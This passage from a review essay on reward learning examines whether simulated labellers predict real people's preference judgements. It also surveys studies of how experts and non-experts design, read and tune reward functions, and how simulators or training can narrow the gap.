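| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The paper's comparison gives two tasks the same average scripted score, 57.6, and the same spread between runs, 5.4 points. The main results confirm both averages but give the sweeping task a spread of 7.4, so the 5.4 listed for that task seems to be a copying error.

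The average score fell slightly, from 78.6 with scripted labels to 75.5 with human labels, and on five of the seven tasks the two were nearly the same. More than three-quarters of the total loss comes from a single Walker dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The runs varied by only 2 points with scripted labels and 7 with human ones, so luck in training is unlikely to explain that drop.

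That result looks worse when compared with the score for zero reward. The agent scores about 101 even when the reward contains no information, because an offline algorithm keeps it close to the recorded behaviour and half of these recordings show an expert. With 10 human labels it scored 10 points lower, so the learned reward seems to have been worse than zero reward, although the difference is only about two standard errors.

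On other datasets, too, an agent gets part of its score from copying the recordings. VOTP beat zero reward by an average of 24.5 points with scripted labels and 21.3 with human labels. Switching from scripted to human labels therefore reduced the gain over zero reward by 13%, while the raw score fell by 4%.

With so few labels, individual mistakes matter, and VOTP spreads the effect of each one to all the unlabelled pairs that resemble it. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in ten answers is 65%. The people who labelled Walker also followed an instruction to mark down abnormal walking, which the built-in reward doesn't measure directly. Either the mistakes or the instruction could explain the drop, but neither explains why human labels did slightly better for the hopping robot.

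Luu and colleagues left the hopping recordings from a partly trained robot out of this comparison. In their main results, they used human labels for this dataset because they found scripted labels ineffective there for every method, even in large numbers. Kim and colleagues had found the reverse with the standard model on the same recordings, where it scored 62.8 with scripted labels and 11.6 with human ones. So two teams can disagree even about which kind of label works better on a given dataset.

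The hopping dataset also provides the only comparison in the main results between VOTP and other methods using human labels. VOTP scored 91.1, compared with 36.5 for a version that learns only from the 10 real labels and 90.5 for a rival method, Flow-to-Better. Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a physical robot arm, using one person's labels for two tasks. It lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened a drawer in 7 of 10, while the version without inferred labels succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task. The robot results favour VOTP, as the simulated ones did, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance.

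### What carried over

The table sets these results against the three things that might carry over from a simulation.

| Study | Absolute performance | Size of the advantage | Ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Usually the same or slightly lower with people, higher on Ant | Not tested with people | Not tested with people |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Similar in five games, lower in three, higher in one | Not tested with both teachers | Not tested with both teachers |
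| Kim and colleagues | Same for the new method, 9–11 points lower for the others | Much larger with people | Same overall, different for walking and hopping |
| An and colleagues | Similar for two methods, much higher with people for the third | Smaller with people against the third method | Best method unchanged |
| Luu and colleagues | 3 points lower on average, 17 points lower on one dataset | Not tested with both teachers on the same task | Not tested with both teachers on the same task |

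Only two of these studies tested several methods with both simulated and real people, and in both studies the method with the best average stayed the best. AlpacaFarm's rankings for language models also held up well. The size of an advantage is much less predictable, because it grew with human labels in one of the two studies and shrank in the other. Reducing simulated gains by a standard factor to estimate the gains with real people would have given the wrong answer for Preference Transformer.

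These experiments provide little evidence about methods that choose their own queries. Kim and colleagues picked queries at random. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which several versions of the learned reward disagreed most, but they compared this rule with random selection only on scripted labels, where it made results worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues then dropped the rule in favor of random selection because it had not performed any better.

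A designer who wants to know whether well-chosen questions are worth the effort needs other evidence. In Zhou and Biyik's study, for example, the advantage of information gain did not carry over to crowdworkers' labels.

### Who answered the questions

These results come from a small number of people. Kim and colleagues trained each model eight times, but every run used the same human labels. The reported spread therefore reflects variation in training, but not how the score would change with another labeller. If one labeller disliked a limping robot more than most people do, that preference would influence all eight agents.

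Kim and colleagues answered their own queries because crowdworkers can be noisy and take effort to train. Their labels probably contain fewer mistakes than an ordinary user's would, which makes the losses in their human condition more striking. But the newcomers who labelled Luu and colleagues' robot-arm tasks did almost as well as the scripted teacher, averaging 67.2 against 67.6, perhaps because ten obvious comparisons need no expertise.

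Contractors in the two Atari studies could also mark a pair as impossible to compare, and the researchers discarded those pairs. Suppose a person errs on 5% of easy pairs and guesses on hard ones, and a fifth of pairs are hard. She would get 14% of her labels wrong if she had to answer everything, but only 5% if she skipped the hard pairs. Letting people skip is a good idea in practice, but the resulting labels overstate how reliable people would be if they had to answer every query. It may also work less well with a method that keeps asking about the pairs people would rather skip.

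The instructions also made people judge more like the scripted teacher. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors what counted as good behaviour in each task. For the hopping robot, this was moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. They also told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip. Knox and colleagues found that, without such instructions, people tend to consider where a clip leaves the agent, which a scripted teacher that adds up the reward does not do. In all of these comparisons on tasks with a built-in reward, people were applying a goal that someone else had already chosen, whereas a reward designer often has to work out her goal while she answers.

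### Scoring by the built-in reward

The scripted teacher answers according to the same reward that later grades the agent, which gives it an advantage over any person who wants something slightly different. Suppose the built-in reward is one point per metre walked. A robot trained on scripted labels walks 10 metres with a limp, while a robot trained on Alice's labels walks 9 metres without one. Alice's robot scores 1 point lower on the benchmark. But if she would deduct 3 points for the limp, the first robot is worth 7 points to her and her own is worth 9, so by her standard the scripted labels produced the worse robot by 2 points.

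Under this kind of scoring, people can beat an error-free scripted teacher mainly by giving the agent credit for progress that makes the task easier to learn, as they did in Ant and Enduro. In Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the same habit hurt results, at least as measured by the game score. The game score can't show whether the passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge is a failure, because that depends on how much the labellers minded seeing the character die.

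Researchers can reduce the mismatch by removing the parts of the built-in reward that depend on things people can't see. The standard robot tasks subtract points for using large forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because forces don't show up in a video. The walking tasks in Kim and colleagues' experiments include a similar penalty, so part of the score depends on something a labeller could hardly judge. Kim and colleagues defend using the built-in reward as a measure by arguing that their labellers were experts who knew the tasks.

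They also tried a more direct measure that doesn't use the built-in reward. For the maze tasks, human evaluators compared pairs of trajectories from agents trained on different learned rewards, without being told which was which. Over 40 sets of trajectories, the evaluators preferred Preference Transformer's agents to those of both other models. However, the evaluators were again the authors, and they skipped pairs in which both agents had failed equally.

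Some tasks have no built-in reward. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a similar robot double backflips, which their standard model failed to learn. The evidence for both results is a video of the robot. These tasks are much closer to what a reward designer does, because nobody had a good formula for a backflip, but without a formula a scripted teacher has nothing to base its answers on. To compare human and scripted teachers on such a task, researchers would have to write the best reward they could for the scripted teacher, train an agent from each teacher's answers, and ask the person who gave the human labels which agent she prefers.

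## What is known about real people designing rewards

Someone who writes a reward function has to predict what an agent will do to maximise it, often in places she has never seen, whereas people who compare clips judge behaviour that has already happened. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Although the crash penalty looks cautious at five times the reward for a safe trip, a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than a parked car. At that crash rate, the penalty would have to exceed 90 points for staying parked to score higher.

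Hardly anyone who compared the two cars directly would choose the one that crashes on every tenth trip. A designer could therefore label clips almost perfectly and still write a reward that causes crashes. A mistake in the reward also does more harm than a mistake in a label, because a wrong weight affects everything the agent does, while several hundred other labels can outweigh a wrong one.

A designer who compares reward functions by watching the behaviour each one produces is judging behaviour, as a labeller does. If she sees only the weights, she has to predict the behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* assumes the first case, which is easier, and predicts nearly optimal answers when the set of rewards is small.

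### How experts write rewards

Most experts design reward functions by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving publications whose authors described their design process.

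Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people who had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to design a reward, choose a learning algorithm and train an agent. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The goal is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

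A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for other things, such as thirst.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards led to the intended behaviour, compared with only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 rewards (53%) failed to express the task, because an agent that maximised one of them perfectly would do something else in at least some layouts.

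One expert gave −0.05 points for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent can collect 0.5 points a step by standing at the water and never eating, even though each number seems reasonable. The table gives the approximate average points per step.

| What the agent does | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water and drinks when thirsty | 0.45 | 0.45 |
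| Goes back and forth between water and food | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The agent gets more reward by eating when the food is nearby, but by staying at the water when the food is far away, because it often gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back. Booth and colleagues found the same thing when they computed the best policy for this reward function.

They trace many of these failures to a shared habit. Of the 30 experts, 83% ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, without working out how the points would add up over time. Only 30% mentioned accumulation, including the expert in the example, who remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. It isn't clear whether the expert said this before or after making the final choice.

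The model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that a Boltzmann designer knows what behaviour each reward will produce, so she can't make this kind of mistake systematically. The experts in this study often didn't know, and their errors tended to go in the same direction, so combining several experts' rewards might not remove the errors.

The results do support another part of the model. Many rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones, as inverse reward design predicts. The match is imperfect because the participants knew their reward had to work in every layout.

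### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also express the task correctly and still train some agents badly. Booth and colleagues tested for this in 22 of the experts, leaving out those who had tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on all of each expert's rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted an expert's final reward as overfitted if an earlier one clearly beat it with any of the three algorithms. By this definition, 15 of the 22 experts (68%) had overfitted.

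In the paper's example, when the agent was trained with one algorithm, an expert's earlier reward kept it fed for about 28 of every 200 steps. The reward the expert finally chose kept it fed for 0.2 of every 200 steps with the same algorithm.

The 68% probably overstates how much the experts tuned their rewards to their own algorithm, because someone who had tuned nothing could easily meet the definition. A difference of four steps per episode was enough to count, and the final reward had to hold up under all three algorithms. Booth and colleagues also found that rewards that do well with one algorithm often do badly with another. Across 107 rewards that participants wrote, the rank correlation between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, where 0 means no relation. If the rankings were unrelated, a reward picked at random from four would come top under all three algorithms only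 one time in 64.

Even so, the result is a problem for any method that shows trained agents to designers. A designer may reject a good reward because the agent failed to learn from it. If the program assumes that the agent maximised the reward perfectly, it will infer that she dislikes behaviour she never saw. The 2018 simulations avoided this problem because their agents planned instead of learning.

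### One environment at a time

A designer usually wants one reward that works in every environment, but a change that fixes behavior in one may break it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and had a program combine them.

Suppose Alice's first map has grass and gravel, and she sets the penalties at 1 and 3. Her second map has gravel and mud, and she sets those at 1 and 2. The two values for gravel conflict, but the behaviour is consistent, because the robot chooses grass over gravel and gravel over mud. The program looks for a true reward under which both behaviours score well, rather than averaging the numbers. It applies the formula from inverse reward design to each map and treats the two rewards as independent evidence, which would be wrong if Alice carried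 a mistaken weight from one map to the next.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with two groups of online workers, who were not reward engineers. Thirty people set sliders for the terrains in five grid maps, and 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase, and a person's head and torso. Everyone designed rewards both for one environment at a time and for all the environments together. The researchers showed participants the path that a hidden true reward produced and asked them to reproduce it, so that they could calculate regret.

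| Separate rewards compared with one joint reward | Average over both studies | Grid (p-value) | Robot arm (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 51.4% less | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| Regret in new environments | 69.8% less | below 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| Rated ease of use | 84.6% higher | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

In the grid study, the average ease rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Everyone in that study designed the separate rewards first, so practice or tiredness may have affected how they did with the joint method. The robot study varied the order and had similar results.

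The comparison gave the separate rewards an advantage, because the program treated them as evidence but took the joint reward literally. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied inverse reward design to the joint rewards. This reduced the joint rewards' regret in the grid study, but the separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies. So the method can improve rewards that real people wrote, even though its formula for how people choose is only approximate.

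Three follow-up studies on grids, with 80 people each, tested what the advantage of separate design depends on. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. Separate design lowered regret with three, five, seven and nine maps, but saved a significant amount of time only with five maps.

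One follow-up also compared maps where many different slider settings produced the target path with maps where only a few did. People took longer on maps with few workable settings (p < 0.0001), but sets of these maps led to rewards with lower regret in new environments (p < 0.0001). The harder maps were more informative because a setting that works on one of them rules out more of the wrong rewards.

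That is encouraging for active methods, but Ratner's participants could keep moving the sliders until the robot's path matched the target, so they could see when they had made a mistake. A designer comparing two suboptimal reward functions has no target to check her answer against.

### Predicting behaviour from a reward

People may be better at reading a reward function than at writing one. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested both skills with 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half watched a robot do a simple task and were asked to write a reward that would produce the same behaviour. The other half saw a reward and were asked to pick, from three videos, the behaviour it would produce. Each person did this for three tasks, such as moving a suitcase or stacking blocks.

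The writers got 47% of their rewards right, while the readers picked the right video 91% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because the readers would have scored 33% by guessing. In a small follow-up with clearer videos, writers got 67% right, which suggests that part of the difficulty was understanding the demonstration. The tasks had no randomness and only six or seven facts to track.

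Practitioners did much worse at reading rewards in the study by Muslimani and colleagues, which used the hunger and thirst task. Eleven people saw pairs of reward functions, taken or adapted from those Booth's participants had written, and tried to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 examples of behaviour. When they saw only the reward functions and the ranked examples, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the eleven did no better than chance. The researchers had deliberately included misleading pairs, such as rewards on different scales. Small differences in reward also add up over the task's 200 steps, which makes behaviour harder to predict from the reward's four numbers.

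The researchers then added a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking. Without ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

and runs from −1 to 1. In the driving example, suppose a person ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as a safe trip, staying parked, a 10% chance of a crash and a certain crash. The reward function reverses the middle two and agrees on the other five pairs, so it scores (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

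| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Workload (1–7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| With the score | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| With the score and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also exclude ranking the 12 examples, which involves up to 66 comparisons.

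The researchers generated that ranking from the number of steps without hunger, not from a person's judgments, and they used the same measure to decide which reward trained better agents. The score therefore contained error-free information about the right answer. The score would be less useful if a real expert ranked some examples wrongly.

Still, the improvement is large enough that a value of beta measured with one interface may be badly wrong for another. The true rewards were the same in all three conditions, so a simulated designer with a fixed beta would have been equally accurate in each. If every pair had the same reward gap, beta would have to be about four times as high to raise accuracy from 65% to 93%.

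### Tuning eight weights

In a later experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The expert judgements came from a real person, one of the paper's authors, who compared 148 pairs of clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. After every change, all participants saw how many points their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score. Nobody could watch an agent trained on their weights, because training would have taken too long.

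Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the other group. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the difference is only about 1.6 times its own standard error. The 20% average is also misleading, because with five people, a standard error that large is possible only if about four of them designed rewards that almost never worked and one designed a reward that almost always did.

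The score lowered the reported workload by 30%, but tuning was still laborious. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, train agents on them and revise the code based on the results. People no longer need to choose the numbers in the reward function, but someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is what they wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such methods and includes a small study in which two of its authors rated videos of the trained robots.

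The ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple arm movements (0.78), but much less for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Video also did not show everything that mattered. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Even a careful designer who compared it with a gentler robot by watching could easily pick the wrong one.

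The scores were also flawed. Of 67 trained humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The raters agreed less about what looked natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). A designer's answers may therefore depend on whether she thinks the question is about the result or how the robot achieved it.

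Two raters can show that some behaviour is plainly bad, but they weren't designing rewards. The main comparison of methods used no human feedback. REvolve, which originally relied on human preferences, did best of the published methods overall, but in this comparison the benchmark score replaced those preferences. Its lead could be larger or smaller with real designers.

### What active inverse reward design still takes for granted

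Ratner's results suggest that people can choose rewards by looking at the resulting behaviour, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* requires, when they know what they are aiming for. The results also give some support to feature queries, which could use sliders like Ratner's. But Ratner's participants set all the weights for an environment, whereas a feature query fixes most of them, sometimes at values that make the robot behave oddly. People may find it harder to choose the best value for one weight when the others are wrong.

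Booth's study makes the assumption of independent errors look doubtful, at least for rewards that people write themselves. Showing designers the behaviour a reward produces might prevent them from ranking situations one by one. They could still overlook something in that behaviour, such as the force on a patient's arm, and make the same mistake in every query.

When choosing the next test environment, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* makes the stronger assumption that the designer will respond with exactly the true reward. This keeps the calculation manageable, and the paper reports that it worked well in practice. But more than half of Booth's experts couldn't write a reward that expressed even a simple, fully explained task. A program that assumes perfect answers will overestimate what it can learn from a difficult environment. Besides using simulated designers, the paper includes a study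 with robotics experts.

The human studies described here leave several assumptions untested. Muslimani's practitioners chose between two rewards at a time, so their results don't show whether accuracy falls when people choose among five or ten. None of the studies compared queries chosen by information gain with random ones. Participants always had a goal (a path to reproduce, hunger to avoid or an expert's ranking to match), so the studies don't test designers who are still working out what they want.

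## Whether better simulators or better-prepared people close the gap

Researchers can narrow the gap between simulated and real designers by fitting the simulator to records of what people do, or by changing people's training, the display or the question so that their answers better match the method's assumptions. Both approaches have had some success, though mostly on tasks that are easier to study than reward design.

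### A simulator fitted to real conversations

The most direct test of a better simulator concerns chatbots. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user that each copy talked to. Two language models scored each conversation to provide the reward, so the simulated user only supplied one side of the conversation and never answered a query about which behaviour was better.

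Suh and colleagues' simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user with a particular aim, such as making a text more concise. They also tried opening with a real user's first message and giving the role-player a personality trait, such as impatience. For the last simulator, they trained the same language model further on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and well organised, while real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated.

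The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the assistants on writing tasks, such as a blog post about learning a language. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
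| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player made no difference that people could detect, while training with the fitted simulator gave a modest but clear improvement.

The human study tested only the simplest role-player, so it may exaggerate how much fitting is needed. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests with replies judged by language models, the win rate over the untrained assistant was 55.4% after training with the simplest role-player, 61.3% with personalities added and 68.4% with the fitted simulator. WildBench may favour the fitted simulator because its requests also come from WildChat, although from conversations held out of the released data. The human study also covered only writing. On WildBench,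 the fitted simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and was not significant in maths or coding.

A more capable language model did not make a better role-player. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the role-player with newer and larger ones, the assistant's win rate on WildBench stayed between 60% and 63%. The win rate rose from 68% to 75% when they doubled the size of the fitted simulator to about 32 billion parameters. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fitted model learns more from the human data.

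### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Tests with simulators had already suggested a problem before the human study. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator, including a second fitted simulator trained on later WildChat conversations and used only for testing. The table gives the average score out of 100 from language-model judges.

| Simulator used for the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the simplest role-player | Trained with the fitted simulator |
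|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player. When tested with either fitted simulator, the assistant trained with the role-player scores about 10 points lower than the one trained with the fitted simulator. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator does well even with role-players that were not used in its training.

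A researcher who had only the role-player would have reported a gain of 20 points over the untrained assistant, with no reason to doubt it. The fitted simulators correctly showed which trained assistant people would prefer. But they overestimated the one trained on the role-player, which gained 12 points in their tests and nothing with people. The scores apparently came from the same two judges that supplied the reward in training, so part of the 12 points may reflect what those judges rate highly.

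When tested with a role-player that had personalities, the assistant trained on the simplest role-player scored 5 points below the one trained with the fitted simulator. A tester can therefore detect some of an assistant's dependence on its simulator without fitting a new simulator to people.

None of this measures how people answer reward queries, and a 7-point difference in win rates between chatbots doesn't show how much regret a reward designer would save. But the reason the test was misleading also applies to reward design. *Active Inverse Reward Design* also tested its method with the simulated designer it was built for, and a method can do well in such a test by exploiting regularities that real people don't share. The same method could easily be run with a simulated designer who judges clips by segment regret, or who overlooks one feature for a whole session. If the method's advantage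 over random querying disappeared, there would be good reason to doubt that advantage. If it survived, the result would be somewhat more convincing, though real designers could still differ from both simulated ones.

The fitted simulator would be harder to copy because no one has a million recorded answers from reward designers. Suh and colleagues also point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and theirs learned from people talking to older chatbots. An active method makes this problem worse because it deliberately asks questions that may be unlike any in the records.

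### Simulated listeners at YouTube Music

One company has fitted simulated users to real answers about preferences. New users of YouTube Music see a list of artists and select the ones they like. The program chooses which artists to show next based on their earlier selections and skips, and users can stop whenever they want. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated users to test new ways of choosing the artists.

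Each simulated user has two parts. The first generates a listener, including their location, device and favourite artists. Hsu and colleagues inferred real listeners' favourites from the artists they spent most time listening to in the weeks after they joined. The second part predicts whether this listener will select or skip an artist and whether they will then continue or quit. Its predictions depend on the session so far, so the way a simulated user answers can change during a session, unlike a Boltzmann designer's.

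The researchers trained the simulator on sessions from several earlier selection methods, because a simulator trained on only one may poorly predict how people respond to another. They then tested it on a new method that favoured artists with a high predicted chance of selection. The table gives the changes relative to the existing method, with 95% intervals.

| | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
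|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.8% (−5.1 to 3.0) | −1.3% (−3.6 to 1.1) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.4% (−0.1 to 2.8) | −1.0% (−1.7 to −0.3) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.2% (0.0 to 2.4) | −0.8% (−1.2 to −0.4) |

The simulation came closer than the live experiment to what happened after launch. But the changes were small, and for selections every interval includes zero, though the last one barely does. The simulation's narrower intervals cover only the randomness of drawing simulated users, so simulating more users would narrow the intervals without bringing the prediction any closer to what people do.

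Hsu and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among three new models for predicting selections. The best had a simulated gain of 1.2% in the rate at which users selected the artists they saw, with an interval that included zero. In a live experiment, the gain was 2.1%, with an interval from 0.2% to 3.9%.

In the last test, the researchers compared three settings of the trade-off between showing artists a user will probably select and covering a wide range of music. The simulation ranked the settings in the same order as a large live test, while only one of three smaller live tests did.

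This agreement is weak evidence. In the large live test, the best two settings increased selections by 0.79% and 0.75%, each with an uncertainty of more than a percentage point, so their true order is unknown. A simulator that ranked three settings at random would match any given order one time in six. The simulated gain for the top setting was 2.35%, about three times the live figure, although the intervals overlap.

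The study measured how many artists people selected. A program could increase that number by showing only famous musicians, without learning people's taste any better. The evidence therefore supports using fitted simulators to predict how people will respond to a new set of questions, but it doesn't show that they can predict regret. To approach that, an experimenter could use the later listening records to check what each method learned against what the person chose afterwards, instead of treating the answers as the truth. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that early recommendations influence later listening, so this check isn't independent of the answers.

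### Language models as annotators

A language model can also stand in for the person who answers the queries. AlpacaFarm is still one of the better-checked examples of this.

Dubois and colleagues added random reversals to the simulated judgements for training but left them out when they scored the finished models, because uniform noise doesn't change a ranking. If judges prefer a model's replies with probability p, reversing 25% of answers changes that to

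0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

which halves every lead and keeps the order. Errors that depend on the content don't have this property. A judge who tends to overrate long replies will move the wordier models up the ranking, however many replies it compares.

More recent work often relies on checks others have made. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Pep, a program that asks a new user up to five questions before answering their request. A request may involve 20–30 possible preferences, such as how much detail to give, but each simulated user cares about only two to four of them. Pep learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, picks its questions by information gain and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about.

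Its replies matched the simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for an assistant trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the gain came from the learned correlations, and choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation.

Bose and colleagues took their simulated users and scoring rules from an earlier benchmark, PrefDisco, and rely on its human evaluation as evidence that they are realistic. That evaluation is useful for checking the parts of the simulation, but it didn't test the 12-point advantage. Pep's training and test profiles also came from the same benchmark. Most of Pep's advantage comes from its predictions about the questions it skipped, and these will be less accurate if real people's preferences are correlated differently from those in the profiles.

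The simulated users can also say what they want on any point. Bose and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman with a headache who doesn't know that ibuprofen could harm her baby. If asked whether she has concerns about medicine safety, she might say no. Reward designers are in a similar position when a query is about something they have never considered.

### Teaching people to answer as the method assumes

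The other remedy is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game from the study by Knox and colleagues, in which a program can assume that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it (partial return) or by how far the van departs from the best decisions (segment regret). They tested three ways of moving people towards one of these rules:

- Showing the numbers. As people compared two clips, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret. No one told them to use the numbers. After exclusions, 39 to 43 people took part in each condition.

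- Training. People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised using it with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs without help. Each condition had ten people.

- Rewording the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judging by partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for regret, which reflected better decision-making. Each condition had nine people.

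In a follow-up to the second study, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a spaceship game. The table shows how often people's answers matched the rule the researchers wanted them to follow.

| Change | Rule | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
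| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had the largest effect for regret and one of the largest for partial return, but it requires the true reward, so it can't be used in practice. Training raised agreement with partial return by 22 points and with regret by 7. The 7-point gain is only about 2.3 times its standard error even if every answer is treated as independent, and answers from the same ten people are not.

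The new wording raised agreement with partial return by 10 points but did not raise agreement with regret. Changing the wording takes almost no effort, so a 10-point gain is worthwhile. Other wordings may do better, since the researchers chose the questions by voting among themselves.

People already leaned towards judging by regret, which left less room for improvement. Regret is also harder to calculate. In the spaceship game, people trained to use regret had more trouble staying focused (2.4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, against 1.2) and rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they had learned (4.6 out of 7, against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

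Wording can also have unintended effects. In another follow-up, tunnels carried the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to make them judge by the expected outcome. Their answers did not shift significantly in that direction, but they fitted the regret model significantly better than answers to the neutral question did.

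The researchers excluded many participants for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a clip that ended in the worst possible outcome. In the wording study, they removed 33 of 60 people. In the training study, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. A company that pays labellers can exclude people this way, just as it can filter out inconsistent annotators, but someone designing a reward for her own robot can't be replaced.

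### Whether conformity helps

Answers that fit the model better aren't necessarily more accurate about what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how a person turns their reward into an answer, not the reward itself. Suppose Alice sees a van collect two coins while driving away from its destination. Without training, she might mark it down for going the wrong way. If she has learned to judge only what happens in the clip, she credits it for the coins. Her answer is then a poor guide to which driving she prefers overall, but a program that assumes partial return will correctly infer that she values coins.

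The researchers argue that the training did more than help people understand the game's scoring. They note that everyone had passed a comprehension test, and that a better understanding of the scoring should have made people's answers fit both rules better. Instead, the answers mainly fitted the rule they had been taught.

A better check is whether the learned rewards improved, and in most comparisons they did. The researchers trained on samples of different sizes from each set of answers and counted how often the learned reward led to nearly optimal driving by the game's true scoring. The changes helped even for regret in the spaceship game, where people's agreement with the rule hadn't increased, which suggests that agreement alone is an imperfect guide to how good the learned reward is.

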